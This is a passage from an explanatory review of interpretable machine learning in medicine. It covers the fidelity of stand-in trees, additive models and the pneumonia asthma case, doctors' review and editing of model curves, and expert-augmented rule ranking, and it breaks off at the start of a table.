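The original paper claims that tree regularization makes networks easier to simulate "without sacrificing predictive power", but its detailed sepsis results are less favourable. The last column of the table below gives the average path length for each outcome. For models that are not trees, the path length is measured in the tree that copies them. All three networks are the same size.

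| Model | AUROC, death in hospital | AUROC, ventilation | Questions per outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.70 | 0.82 | 6.5 |
| Decision tree fitted to the patient records | 0.70 | 0.85 | 15.2 |
| Network, no path penalty | 0.73 | 0.88 | 18.8 |
| Network, λ = 2,000 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 9.6 |
| Network, λ = 5,000 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 5.2 |

The sepsis clinician in the study read trees from the network with λ at 2,000. Compared with no penalty, that setting halved the number of questions and lowered AUROC by about 0.01 for death and 0.04 for ventilation. For ventilation, the network did slightly worse than an ordinary decision tree fitted directly to the patient records, although the ordinary tree was longer. A hospital that can accept 15 questions might prefer to use that tree instead of the network, because clinicians would then be reading the model in use.

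### What a fidelity of 0.81 means

If the hospital keeps the network, it needs to know the tree's fidelity, which is the share of cases in which the tree gives the same answer as the network.

| Data | Outcome | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | Death in hospital | 0.81 |
| Sepsis | 90-day mortality | 0.88 |
| Sepsis | Mechanical ventilation | 0.90 |
| Sepsis | Drugs to raise blood pressure (median) | 0.92 |
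| Sepsis | Drugs to raise blood pressure (maximum) | 0.93 |
| HIV | CD4 count below 200 | 0.84 |
| HIV | Treatment success | 0.88 |
| HIV | Trouble taking the drugs as directed | 0.90 |
| HIV | Death | 0.93 |
| HIV | Onset of AIDS | 0.93 |

A fidelity of 0.81 means that the tree and the network agree on 81 patients out of 100. (The sepsis network makes a prediction every hour, so the cases may be patient-hours rather than patients.) A clinician who runs the tree perfectly will still mispredict the network for the other 19. If clinicians were right about the tree 77% of the time, like the lay participants in the study by Slack and colleagues, and their mistakes were independent of the tree's, they would predict the network correctly for about 67 patients: 62 for whom both the clinician and the tree are right, and 4 or 5 for whom both are wrong and the errors cancel out.

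Fidelity, like a simulation score, needs a baseline. If the network predicts death for 15 out of 100 patients, a tree with no questions that predicts survival for everyone has a fidelity of 0.85, which is better than 0.81. If the network predicts death for 40 patients, the same tree scores only 0.60, and 0.81 is a real improvement. The fidelity table in *Beyond Sparsity* has no such baseline, so readers can't tell from it which case is closer to the truth.

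Fidelity also doesn't show which patients the tree and the network disagree on. Suppose the network predicts death for 15 patients and the tree for 10, but only three patients are on both lists. Then 12 patients are predicted to die only by the network and 7 only by the tree, so the fidelity is again 0.81. A clinician relying on the tree would miss 12 of the network's 15 predictions of death.

A partial remedy is to report fidelity separately for each endpoint of the tree, as *ReasonX* (2026) does. A reader could then see, for example, that the tree matches the network for 98% of patients at one endpoint but only 60% at another. These figures cover only the patients in the sample, so the tree and the network could still disagree about a patient with a rare combination of features that is missing from it.

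Wu and colleagues consider a fidelity of exactly 1 undesirable in some sense, because they want the network to depart from the tree on difficult patients whom a simple tree would get wrong. This is reasonable if the goal is accuracy, but it leaves a clinician who is reviewing the network without a reliable explanation for the patients on whom its extra complexity matters most.

A tree with high fidelity to the network can still be inaccurate. In *Faithful to What?* (2025), a linear stand-in closely matched a neural network that predicted medical insurance costs, but it predicted the actual costs less accurately than the network did. A hospital that uses a stand-in in place of the network therefore has to test it against real outcomes.

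### One tree for each group of patients

A network may be too complicated for any single short tree to approximate, and doctors do not expect one rule to cover every patient. *Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks* (Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2019) therefore divided patients into groups before training and fitted a separate tree to each group, while a single network made all the predictions.

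Clinicians helped to choose the groups. For critical care, the researchers tried three groups by SOFA score, which measures organ failure, and, separately, five groups by type of intensive-care unit. For HIV, they used four groups by the patient's CD4 count at the start: below 200 cells per cubic millimetre, 200 to 300, 300 to 500, and above 500.

The obvious penalty would be the sum of the groups' average path lengths, but training can lower a sum in an unhelpful way. Suppose three groups have path lengths of 2, 3 and 10. If the network starts giving the same answer to everyone in the first group and the same answer to everyone in the second, their trees need no questions. The sum drops from 15 to 10, but the network is now useless for two groups and as hard to follow as ever for the third. On artificial data, the researchers found that the sum did oversimplify some groups like this. They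 therefore penalised only the most complex group:

cost = prediction loss + λ × the largest average path length of any group

In the example, only shortening the third group's tree reduces the penalty. Penalising one group at a time made training take about nine times longer. The researchers attributed this to pairs of groups alternating as the most complex, and solved it with a smoother version of the formula that can penalise several of the most complex groups together.

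On an artificial problem with five regions, the regional method reached 93% accuracy with an average of 8.2 questions. A network trained with the single-tree penalty reached 85% with 6.3 questions, and one trained with no penalty reached 83% with 17.9. Wu and colleagues also report that the regional method was more accurate at short path lengths on the critical-care and HIV data.

Fidelity was 0.900 for critical care and 0.897 for HIV. In the earlier table, fidelity averaged 0.89 for sepsis and 0.90 for HIV, so splitting patients into groups did not clearly make the trees more faithful, though the networks and some of the outcomes were different. Splitting them also gives clinicians more to read, because 15 HIV outcomes and four groups produce 60 trees.

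### What the clinicians said

For the original paper, the researchers showed trees to an expert on treating sepsis. He said they helped him understand what the network might be doing and decide whether he would trust it. The ventilation tree used the oxygen level in the patient's inhaled air, the breathing rate, and the blood levels of carbon dioxide and oxygen. He found this sensible, since all four reflect how well a patient is breathing.

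The tree for death in hospital was harder to accept. It gave a high risk to some young patients without organ failure and a low risk to others with it. These results led to hypotheses about how factors missing from the data had affected training. For HIV, the team's clinical collaborators confirmed that the initial amount of virus and the number of previous treatments were useful for predicting which patients would have trouble taking their drugs.

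An intensive-care specialist later read nine of the regional trees. He liked the groups because they matched how he already thought about patients, including those unlikely to need any intervention. The match is not very surprising, because the researchers had drawn up the groups with intensive-care doctors. He also thought the trees for drugs that raise blood pressure reflected when doctors would use those drugs and when they would choose something else, such as fluids.

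Wu and colleagues write that he verified that a patient's level of consciousness "was indeed a key factor" in predicting ventilation. The wording in the longer paper is that it "should have been a key factor", which could be a complaint that the trees had not used it enough. He asked whether oxygen could appear higher in the tree, to see its effect on ventilation more clearly. He also noticed that the sedation and ventilation trees looked alike and suggested new groups that combined SOFA score with whether the patient was on a ventilator.

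An HIV specialist agreed with what the trees showed about the amount of virus and the risk of death. He noted that the trees for patients with weaker immunity included more drugs, which makes sense because these patients need more aggressive treatment. For one high-risk group, he compared two trees, one copied from the network and one fitted directly to the patient records. He preferred the first because it used more genetic information about the virus, which would help him reason about drug resistance. This comparison involved only one doctor and one pair of trees, and he chose the tree for its usefulness to a doctor, not for how closely it matched the network.

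These comments show that specialists can read the trees and have opinions about them, but they are weak evidence that reading the trees catches faults. The papers describe three individual readers and an unstated number of HIV collaborators, far fewer than the clinician panels in other studies. Nobody had planted errors in the networks, so there is no way to count the faults that the readers missed or the sound branches that they would have rejected. Wu and colleagues say that the HIV specialist "was able to simulate the model's logic", but they report no simulation test. The intensive-care specialist's requests could have been used to test whether a reader's objections improve a network, but the researchers mention working back and forth with experts on the groups only as possible future work.

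### Where the odd branches could have come from

The sepsis expert's surprise at the tree for death in hospital is the closest these studies come to catching a fault. If there was a fault, it could have been in the data, the network or the tree. The patient records might contain a real pattern caused by something the 35 measurements leave out, such as an incurable illness in a young patient whose organs are still working. The network might have learned a pattern that the records do not support. Or the network's predictions for these patients might be sensible, and the tree might be a poor approximation of them.

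The last explanation is plausible because this outcome had the lowest fidelity of the five sepsis outcomes, at 0.81. But it is only a possibility, because the fidelity figures are for networks with 50 hidden states. The expert read trees copied from a network with 100, and the table does not list that network's fidelity.

The branches may also have been based on few patients. The researchers required each endpoint of a sepsis tree to cover at least 1,000 training records. These appear to be hourly records, so at 15 hours per patient, 1,000 of them could come from about 70 people.

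The expert could not tell from the tree alone where the fault lies, but developers could find out by running the network on the young patients in the odd branches. If the network gave those without organ failure a low risk, the tree would be wrong about the network. If it gave them a high risk, developers would then check how many of them had died. Many deaths would point to a factor missing from the records, and few would point to an error in the network.

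Repeating the training also helps, because a branch that appears in only one run deserves less attention. On artificial data with a strong penalty, seven of ten runs produced trees with the same structure, and the other three produced similar trees. With a weak penalty, the trees varied widely. The researchers report that the sepsis trees were also nearly identical from run to run under a strong penalty. This consistency rules out some chance effects of training, but a short tree could still misdescribe the network in the same way every time.

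### Recent stand-in trees and a test with planted flaws

Researchers still offer stand-in trees to clinicians based on fidelity figures like these. *Enhanced machine learning and hybrid ensemble approaches for Coronary Heart Disease prediction* calls the insights from its tree "readily interpretable by clinicians". *Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in HFpEF* used trees with at most three questions per patient to copy models of how much individual heart-failure patients benefit from treatment, and it presents the trees as rules doctors could apply at the bedside. Across four trials, the trees gave the same result as the models for 77.6% to 82.3% of patients, so a doctor using a tree would reach a different conclusion from the model for about one patient in five.

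*Risk factors and a predictive model for steinstrasse formation* concerns children who have had shock-wave treatment for kidney stones, after which fragments can pile up and block the tube to the bladder. Its stand-in tree has 13 endpoints and agrees with the original model 84.4% of the time. No endpoint had a complication rate above 50%, so always answering "no complication" would probably also agree with the model often. The high-risk rule rests on six children, three of whom had the complication. The rules are in standardised units, such as an age above −0.52, so a doctor would have to convert each child's measurements before using the tree. But the tree by itself reached an AUROC of 0.858 on outside data, which is a better reason to consider using it than its agreement with the model.

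A late-2026 study, *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (Liu and Yang, 2026), did plant errors, but it had a language model look for them. Liu and Yang trained eight models on data from a large stroke trial and made 24 copies, each with one flaw. Some copies underestimated risk for a subgroup of patients, some reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and some had a sudden jump in risk at an arbitrary point. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra examined each copy three times by asking it for predictions, and found the flaw in 69 of 72 attempts. All three failures involved the copy with the smallest reversed effect.

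The test was easier than a real review in that the instructions described the three kinds of flaw to look for. A simple program written to find those kinds of flaw caught all 24. Of the language model's 1,089 reports that a program could check, 60% failed the check, mostly because the flaw was real but small, and 15% described something that the program could not find in the model under review at all.

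Researchers could give clinicians the same test by planting a flaw in a network and asking them to find it in the stand-in tree, but the tree might not reproduce the flaw. The subgroups in Liu and Yang's study contained 6% to 13% of the patients, and a tree with a fidelity of 0.90 can disagree with the network on 10%. Such a tree could leave out a flawed subgroup and still look faithful.

A longer stand-in model is less likely to leave things out, but it is harder to read. The language model also wrote its own stand-ins, which were sums of simple terms rather than trees. These had a median of 128 terms and reproduced 97.6% of the variation in the original models' risk scores, compared with 95.9% for an analyst's version with 42 terms. Liu and Yang concede that a clinician could not read one of the language model's versions at a glance.

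## Reading the curves of an additive model, and the asthma case

A hospital doesn't need a stand-in model if clinicians can read the one it runs. An additive model is a common choice for records made up of named measurements. It gives the patient a score for each feature, adds the scores and converts the total into a probability. Developers can plot each feature's scores as a curve, and these same curves produce the predictions.

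### How the scores add up

Logistic regression is the simplest additive model. All its curves are straight lines, so each extra year of age adds the same amount to the score. A generalized additive model lets the lines bend, so that risk can stay flat until 50 and then climb. Lou, Caruana and colleagues (2013), in *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions*, added terms for selected pairs of features and named the result GA2M. For a yes-or-no outcome, the formula is:

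ln(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here p is the predicted probability, β₀ is a baseline that is the same for everyone, fⱼ is the curve for feature j, and fᵢⱼ is the term for a pair of features, which developers draw as a coloured grid. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds, which are the chance of the outcome divided by the chance of avoiding it. The training program fits the single curves first, then searches the remaining errors for pairs of features that matter together and keeps the most useful pairs.

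In the best-known medical example, *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) trained a GA2M to predict which patients with pneumonia would die. Each of the model's curves averages zero across the training patients. A score above zero raises the predicted risk, and one below zero lowers it. The age curve stays at about −0.27 until age 50, crosses zero at around 70 and reaches +0.35 at 86.

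Suppose an 86-year-old with asthma has pneumonia and a temperature of 41.6°C, and all the other terms add up to zero. The scores for age and temperature below are approximate readings from the model. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* (Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues, 2025) estimated 20% lower odds of death for patients with asthma, using an additive model fitted to records from the same source. The asthma score below is therefore the logarithm of 0.8.

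| Term | Score |
|---|---|
| Baseline (a risk of about 10%) | −2.20 |
| Age 86 | +0.35 |
| Temperature 41.6°C | +1.00 |
| Asthma | −0.22 |
| Total | −1.07 |

The probability is 1 / (1 + e^1.07), or about 26%. Without the asthma term, the total would be −0.85 and the probability 30%, so having asthma lowers this patient's predicted risk.

The scores are log-odds, not percentages. One extra point always multiplies the odds by about 2.7, but it can raise a patient's risk from 0.7% to 1.8% or from 27% to 50%, depending on where the patient starts. A clinician can see from a single curve that fever raises the risk, but not how many percentage points it adds for a particular patient.

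### Readable curves in a model too large to hold in mind

The pneumonia model has 56 terms, one for each of its 46 features and ten for pairs of features, chosen from 1,035 possible pairs. Someone could run it by hand by reading 56 values off the graphs and adding them up, much as participants in the study by Slack and colleagues filled in logistic-regression worksheets. But nobody can keep all 56 graphs in mind at once. A clinician can therefore understand and criticise each part of an additive model without being able to predict the model's output, which makes such models more decomposable than simulatable.

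This is often enough for expert review, because a committee looking for bad patterns can go through the curves one at a time. Checking every curve becomes impractical as the model grows. Caruana and colleagues also trained a GA2M with 4,456 terms on 195,901 hospital patients to predict who would return within 30 days of discharge. They examined only the six terms that added most to the risk of each of three patients. For one high-risk patient, all six were drugs given at the last visit, mostly for cancer or the effects of its treatment. This gives a doctor a useful account of one prediction, but reviewers could miss a bad term if it never ranks near the top for the patients they check.

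Pair terms also make the individual curves harder to use. In the pneumonia model, the term for age and cancer adds the most risk for the youngest patients with cancer, so the age curve alone doesn't give the effect of age for those patients. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) reports a test with 25 people, from novices to experts in machine learning. They were asked how a GA2M's prediction of bicycle rentals would change if the hour changed, which is a form of counterfactual simulation. The effect of the hour was spread over one curve and seven grids, and they got 34% of the answers right. With a second model, which has a few separate curves for each feature, they got 54% right. The researchers had designed the second model themselves, they showed everyone the two models in the same order, and the test did not involve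 clinicians or patients. Still, the 13 participants who called themselves advanced or expert did no better with the GA2M, at 31%, so inexperience was probably not the only reason for the errors.

### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, a large American project tested whether machine learning could help decide which patients with pneumonia to admit to hospital. The plan was to admit patients at high risk of death and treat those at low risk at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models. Their AUROC on one dataset was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, but their lead was only about 0.02 on the dataset that Caruana and colleagues later reused.

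Another team member's method learned readable if-then rules, including one that patients with asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent patients with both conditions straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. But the project's goal was to predict risk before the decision to admit a patient. A model that had learned this pattern could have classed patients with asthma as safe to send home, even though their lower death rate depended on intensive care.

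The researchers could have repaired the network for asthma by removing the asthma feature, retraining without the patients who had asthma, or changing those patients' recorded outcomes. But they set the network aside because they could not tell what else it had learned. Caruana and colleagues give pregnancy as a hypothetical example: if pregnant women also received aggressive care, the network might have learned that pregnancy was protective, and no one would have known to look. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but they could see the negative weight and change it.

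This decision was cautious, but if the gap of 0.09 on the first dataset was real, the simpler model would have ranked many patients less accurately, and some could have been harmed as a result. Nobody can say which choice would have been safer without knowing how many other dangerous patterns the network contained.

### What the later model revealed

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, which covered 14,199 patients, 1,542 of whom died. They trained the models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

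| Model | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |
| Random forest (many decision trees, averaged) | 0.846 |
| LogitBoost (boosted trees) | 0.849 |
| Additive model without pairs | 0.854 |
| GA2M | 0.857 |

The readable model, a GA2M, did at least as well as the opaque models in the table, though the differences are small. Much of its lead over logistic regression seems to have come from the shape of its curves. Medical experts had divided age and the other measurements into ranges by hand for logistic regression, and when the researchers gave the GA2M the same ranges, its AUROC fell by about 0.01.

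Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, and this time the term was easy to see. The researchers found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered it. They suspected the same cause, that these patients may seek help sooner and receive more aggressive care, and proposed removing or editing both terms if further investigation confirmed this.

Other curves exposed quirks in the records. The heart-rate curve was flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute, where most people's heart rates lie, but the dataset contained no values in that range. For 91% of patients the heart rate was recorded as zero, apparently because staff had not measured it or had assumed it was normal. A clinician could have mistaken this gap in the data for a finding about the heart. The curve for blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function, showed a lower risk for patients with no result, probably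 because doctors do not order the test for people who look well. This resembles the lactate pattern in the invented hospital.

Predicted risk jumped at 67 and again at 86, with no clear explanation. Caruana and colleagues suggested that the first jump might reflect retirement and a change of health insurance, and the second a difference in how doctors treat the very old. They also allowed that the second might be an accident of the model. To show how much each curve depended on chance, they trained the model 100 times on resampled data and drew the spread as error bars, which were wide at the oldest ages. *Neural Additive Models* (2020), which describes additive models with a small neural network for each curve, likewise states that the curves show exactly how the model predicts, but not why it learned those shapes or what would happen if a doctor lowered a patient's blood pressure.

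### How much the case proves

The asthma case is good evidence that a dangerous pattern can raise a model's test score and still be obvious to a reader, but much weaker evidence that readers will find such patterns without already knowing about them. Caruana and colleagues knew about the asthma effect before they trained the GA2M, so finding it again was not a blind test.

They also inferred that the neural network had learned the pattern, arguing that if the rule learner had found it, the more accurate network "certainly" had. They describe no test of the network itself, although the project could have run one by changing "asthma" from yes to no in patients' records and comparing the outputs. An opaque model can be checked for a fault that somebody already suspects, but the researchers mainly worried about faults that nobody had thought of.

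The inference was probably correct. In records from the same source, Lengerich and colleagues found lower odds of death for patients with asthma, chest pain or chronic lung disease. They report that these effects do not depend on the type of model. The records came from 78 hospitals in 23 states, so testing a model at one more such hospital might well have missed the pattern.

In Caruana and colleagues' figures, a history of chest pain reduced the odds of death by more than 30% and chronic lung disease by 18%, compared with 20% for asthma. They report that the 1990s project had not recognised the problem with chest pain or chronic lung disease, even though anyone on the team could read the weights of its logistic regression. That regression had probably learned the chest-pain effect, in which case the team noticed the asthma weight but missed a larger one.

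The 2015 paper may also have overlooked a problem with creatinine. Lengerich and colleagues found that pneumonia patients with very high creatinine, a sign of failing kidneys, were less likely to die than those with moderately high levels, which they also attribute to aggressive treatment. Caruana and colleagues plotted a creatinine curve but did not list it among their suspect terms. They had no room to discuss every term, so the omission doesn't prove they missed the problem. Nobody has established how many of the 56 terms were unsound, so we can't calculate what share the readers caught.

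Software can help with part of the search. Lengerich and colleagues wrote tests that search each curve for sudden jumps and for places where risk peaks and then falls. These tests can flag the creatinine curve for a clinician to examine. They are less useful for a yes-or-no feature such as asthma, which has only two points, and recognising that one of them is too low takes medical knowledge.

### Twelve doctors and eight curves

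*An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions* (Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues, 2020) tested whether doctors could read a GA2M they had not built. The researchers trained the model on intensive-care records from a Boston hospital to predict, from the first 48 hours of a stay, whether a patient would die in hospital. It had 34 curves for single variables and 34 terms for pairs of variables. A team that included doctors chose eight of these 68 for the test, four that agreed with medical knowledge and four that contradicted it.

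The participants were twelve doctors from the anaesthesia and intensive-care department at University Hospital Münster. After a ten-minute video about the method, each worked through all eight terms on a computer and filled in a questionnaire with four main tasks:

- They read off the score for a given value, and found a value that would produce a given score. They got 91% of these right, and most of the errors came from rounding or from reading the neighbouring value.
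- They judged yes-or-no statements about each term, such as whether a breathing rate of 35 carries a lower risk than a rate of 30. They got 83% right, where guessing would give about 50%. Specialists scored 89% and residents 78%.
- They rated how sure they were of understanding each term. The median answer was "certain".
- They decided whether the term should stay in the model.

Hegselmann and colleagues conclude that doctors can interpret these terms but warn that doctors may overestimate how well they do so. About one in six of the doctors' statements was wrong, though the doctors mostly felt certain. The doctors complained about curves that jumped up and down, pair terms with faint colours, and strange scores at extreme values. They read the terms that contradicted medical knowledge about as accurately as the others.

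The last task is the closest to expert review, and the doctors showed almost no agreement on it. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when everyone agrees and about 0 when agreement is no better than chance, was 0.01 (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.10). If the doctors had consistently rejected the four terms that contradicted medical knowledge and kept the other four, alpha would have been close to 1. So as a group they cannot have done that reliably, even though they could read the graphs.

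Hegselmann and colleagues had expected low agreement because the question left room for interpretation. They think the doctors applied different standards. Some kept most of the terms and planned to treat the predictions with caution, while others kept only the terms that matched their medical knowledge. Clearer instructions might have raised agreement considerably. Under the instructions given, the edited model would have depended heavily on which doctor edited it.

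The experiment did not test simulatability, because nobody had to predict the model's output for a whole patient. It also included only eight terms and twelve doctors from one department.

### Deleting or redrawing a term

When reviewers agree that a term in an additive model is wrong, they can easily delete it, which sets its score to zero for everyone, or redraw its curve. Each curve averages zero over the training patients, so deleting one doesn't change their average total score. *GAM Changer* (2021) describes an interactive tool meant to let doctors make these edits themselves, and notes that they can edit each curve independently.

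For the 86-year-old with asthma, deleting the asthma term raises the predicted risk from 26% to 30%, and changing the term from −0.22 to +0.22 raises it to 35%. Both edits are safer than the original, but as with the diabetes question in the invented tree, the right value can't be determined from the records, so how far to raise the curve is a matter of medical judgment. Caruana and colleagues say that patients with asthma who stay at home have a much higher risk, which would make even 30% too low.

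The test set can't show whether an edit is medically correct either, because its patients with asthma received the same intensive care. So a correct edit may leave the AUROC unchanged or even lower it.

The edit can also fail to remove the pattern, because other features may carry the same information. The pneumonia records also include wheezing. Suppose wheezing has a score of −0.10, partly because many patients who wheeze have asthma and went to intensive care. After a reviewer deletes the asthma term, a wheezing patient with asthma still gets −0.10, partly because of the pattern the reviewer meant to remove. Retraining the model without the asthma feature may make the problem worse. The wheezing score might drop to −0.25 because it now includes some of the effect previously assigned to asthma, and patients who wheeze for other reasons would then also look safer than they are. Caruana and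 colleagues acknowledge that adding or removing features and retraining would change some of the remaining curves. Reviewers also need to check any pair term that includes asthma.

Correlated features can also make a sound term look absurd. Hegselmann and colleagues encountered this with the Glasgow Coma Scale, which measures consciousness by adding up separate scores for eye opening, speech and movement. Their model had a curve for the total and one for each part, and they found that readers would have to interpret all these curves together. Suppose the curve for the total adds 1.5 to the risk score of a patient in a deep coma, and the eye-opening curve subtracts 0.4. A doctor who sees only the eye-opening curve might object that a patient who can't open their eyes should not get a lower risk. Deleting that curve would raise the two curves' combined contribution from 1.1 to 1.5, which is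 higher than the data support.

*GAM Changer* is therefore right that one curve can change without altering the others, but a reviewer can't judge the effect of that change from that curve alone. It would be safer to show related features together, edit them as a group, and then compare the predictions for all patients with asthma before and after the edit. It would also help to check that the predictions for patients with related conditions have not changed.

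### A team that edited a model

Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues (2022), in *Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission prediction model*, carried out a full review at the same hospital. Their model was an explainable boosting machine, a widely used form of GA2M that builds its curves from many small decision trees. It predicted which patients would return to intensive care or die within three days of leaving it, using records of 15,589 stays.

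The records yielded 1,423 features, far too many to review, so the researchers limited the model to at most 80 single curves and 20 pair terms before anyone inspected it. The reviewers were a senior physician who worked in the intensive-care units, a senior physician in charge of the department's data systems, and the model's developer. For each term, they discussed what it showed, checked it against grounds for exclusion they had agreed on in advance, and decided whether any problems were serious enough to remove it.

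This procedure addresses some weaknesses of the earlier experiment. The reviewers used the same criteria, and the physician who knew the data systems was well placed to notice recording quirks that a ward doctor might miss. But a single team made the decisions together, so we don't know whether another team would have removed the same terms.

The final model used 67 features and had an AUROC of 0.680. A version with the 80 curves that the researchers had selected before the review scored 0.681, and an opaque model built from boosted trees scored 0.665. These differences are well within the margin of error. Review and editing reduced accuracy little or not at all on this task, though all the models were fairly weak. The scores don't show that the edits made the model safer, for the same reason that a test set can't show whether the asthma term is safe. The researchers also tried the method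 on records from Boston, where it scored 0.760 against 0.772 for the boosted trees. They trained both models afresh on the Boston data, so this tested the method, not the model the physicians had edited.

Reports of clinicians editing additive models still seem scarce in 2025 and 2026, and work on editing comes mainly from engineering. *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* (2026), which concerns the sideways movement of ground in earthquakes, modifies the learned curves for features whose physics is understood, without retraining the rest. *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) proposes training the most accurate model first and then removing or adding terms on an expert's advice, even if this reduces accuracy.

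*ParamBoost* (2026) builds the expert's knowledge into the model before training. For example, developers can require a curve to rise throughout or to bend in only one direction. In medicine, such a rule could stop predicted risk from falling at very high creatinine levels. But the expert would have to know in advance which curves needed a rule, and the model might still learn the forbidden pattern through a correlated feature. Engineers can often check a curve against a physical law or an experiment, but a doctor who wants to correct the asthma curve has no comparable standard. Success in engineering is therefore only modest evidence that clinical editing will work.

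### Whether hospitals should insist on readable models

In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) repeat an argument that Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made in 2019. They argue that developers should build readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain opaque ones, partly because an explanation may misdescribe the model. They cite COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict reoffending. They say the news organisation ProPublica found that race was important in an approximation of COMPAS and wrongly concluded that it was important in COMPAS itself. A clinician who reads a decision tree that approximates a model can make the same mistake.

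Rudin and colleagues also reject the idea that making a model readable generally makes it less accurate. On tables of meaningful features, they argue, most methods perform about equally well, and where many different models are nearly as good as the best, some of them are likely to be readable. Readable models also help developers find errors in the data, which can make the next version more accurate. A readable model lets people decide whether to trust it, but Rudin and colleagues do not promise that clinicians will.

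The pneumonia and readmission results support Rudin and colleagues on accuracy. In the experiment with the twelve doctors, a GA2M with all 714 available features reached an AUROC of 0.872, about the same as the best neural network on that task. The version that the researchers cut down for review reached 0.850. The loss came from making the model small enough for people to inspect, not from its additive form. Rudin and colleagues accept this distinction, and say that very small models almost always lose some accuracy.

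The philosopher Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, gives a more qualified defence. He thinks opacity matters in medicine when it gets in the way of a purpose, mainly making sure that a model works on new patients and helping clinicians make good decisions with it. He argues that transparency is neither necessary nor sufficient for making sure a model works on new patients, since a model could also generalise well because its training data were large and varied. But he rejects the view that a hospital can judge a model on its results alone, as it would a drug, because evidence that a model performs well carries over to new settings less dependably than evidence from a randomised drug trial.

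Grote then separates two versions of Rudin's proposal. The strong version uses only simple kinds of model, and he thinks it "may not be feasible". The moderate version combines deep learning with readable components, and he considers it much more promising for clinical use. His main example is a neural network for mammograms that imitates how radiologists compare a new image with earlier cases.

The two sides disagree less than this suggests. Rudin and colleagues recommend additive models for large sets of medical records, but for images they too favour neural networks that reason from past cases, because a single pixel means nothing by itself, so a curve for it would be useless. A hospital record with thousands of features is a harder case for them. The readmission model with 4,456 terms had the same AUROC as boosted trees (0.783), and every term could be drawn as a graph. But at five minutes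 a term, a committee would need more than 370 hours to review them all.

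## Asking clinicians for their judgment before they see the data's answer

The twelve doctors who reviewed the curves of an additive model could see each score before they judged it. Someone who sees that a feature lowers the risk can often think of a reason why, and may accept a pattern she would never have predicted. In *Expert-Augmented Machine Learning*, Gennatas, Friedman and colleagues (2019) reversed the order. Clinicians first estimated the risk to patients in a given group, and the researchers then compared the estimates with the recorded deaths. This is probably the most systematic form of expert review in the literature, because every clinician answers the same question about every pattern and each answer can be compared with the records.

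### From 24,508 cases to 126 rules

The data came from MIMIC-II, a public database of intensive-care patients treated at a Boston hospital between 2001 and 2008. The aim was to predict which patients would die in hospital from 17 features, such as age, heart rate and the Glasgow Coma Scale. Nobody could ask doctors to judge 24,508 cases one by one, so the researchers used an existing method called RuleFit to reduce the data to a short list of questions. It has three steps:

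1. A program trains boosted trees, which are small decision trees built one after another.
2. It turns each path through a tree into a rule. "Over 75, with systolic blood pressure below 80 and a coma score below 10" is true of some patients and false of others, so it picks out a group.
3. It puts all the rules, about 2,000 of them, into a logistic regression with a penalty that sets most of the weights to exactly zero.

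In this case, 126 rules kept a weight. The resulting model had a balanced accuracy of 74.4% on held-out patients, compared with 67.3% for a random forest. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of deaths and the share of survivors that a model classifies correctly.

Fifteen clinicians at the University of California, San Francisco, then rated all 126 rules in random order. For each rule, the screen showed the median and range of the relevant features, both in the group the rule described and in all patients, but not how many of the group had died. The clinicians rated how belonging to the group affects the risk of death, from 1 (greatly lowers it) to 5 (greatly raises it). This took them 41 minutes on average, or about 20 seconds a rule.

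The clinicians judged the death rate of a group of patients, which, unlike some curves in an additive model, means something by itself. As in the experiment with the twelve doctors, they did not have to predict the model's output. They also did not judge the model's weights, so this kind of review covers the patterns that went into the model but not how the model combines them. A rule can describe its group correctly and still have an odd weight, because the weight depends on the other 125 rules.

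### Subtracting one ranking from the other

The researchers averaged the fifteen answers for each rule and ranked the rules from the lowest perceived risk to the highest. They ranked them again by the share of each group that had actually died, and subtracted:

rank difference = rank by recorded deaths − rank by clinicians' ratings

A negative number means the clinicians thought the group was in more danger than the records show, and a positive number means they thought it was in less.

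*Expert-augmented machine learning for predicting extubation readiness* (Digitale, Franzon and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to children on ventilators, to predict whether doctors would successfully remove the breathing tube 12 hours later. Its 46 rules were ranked from the lowest chance of success (1) to the highest (46), and the paper reports both the data's rank and the clinicians' rank for the most disputed ones. One of these rules described children who had been on the ventilator for only 12 hours and were less sedated than average. None of these children in the training data came off the ventilator successfully 12 hours later, so the rule ranked 1 in the data. The 25 clinicians thought these children's chances were good and ranked the rule 43. The difference is 1 − 43 = −42, and the most negative difference possible is −45.

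Such a number shows that there is an error, but not whether it lies with the clinicians or the records. Digitale and colleagues suspect that the clinicians misread the rule. They may have pictured a child who was ready to come off the ventilator after 12 hours and so probably had healthy lungs. In the rule, "12 hours" meant only that the child was on a ventilator at that point, and most children needed it for days. The records were also unreliable here. In the original data, none of the children who fitted the rule came off successfully, but 20% did among later patients in the same unit, and 40% did in a second unit.

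In the Boston data, the two rankings mostly agreed. When Gennatas and colleagues divided the rules into fifths by the clinicians' ratings, the death rate rose from each fifth to the next. They then investigated the most extreme 5% of rules at each end, twelve in all.

### What the largest disagreements revealed

| Group described by the rules | Number of rules | Clinicians' estimate of risk, compared with the records | Researchers' explanation |
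|---|---|---|---|
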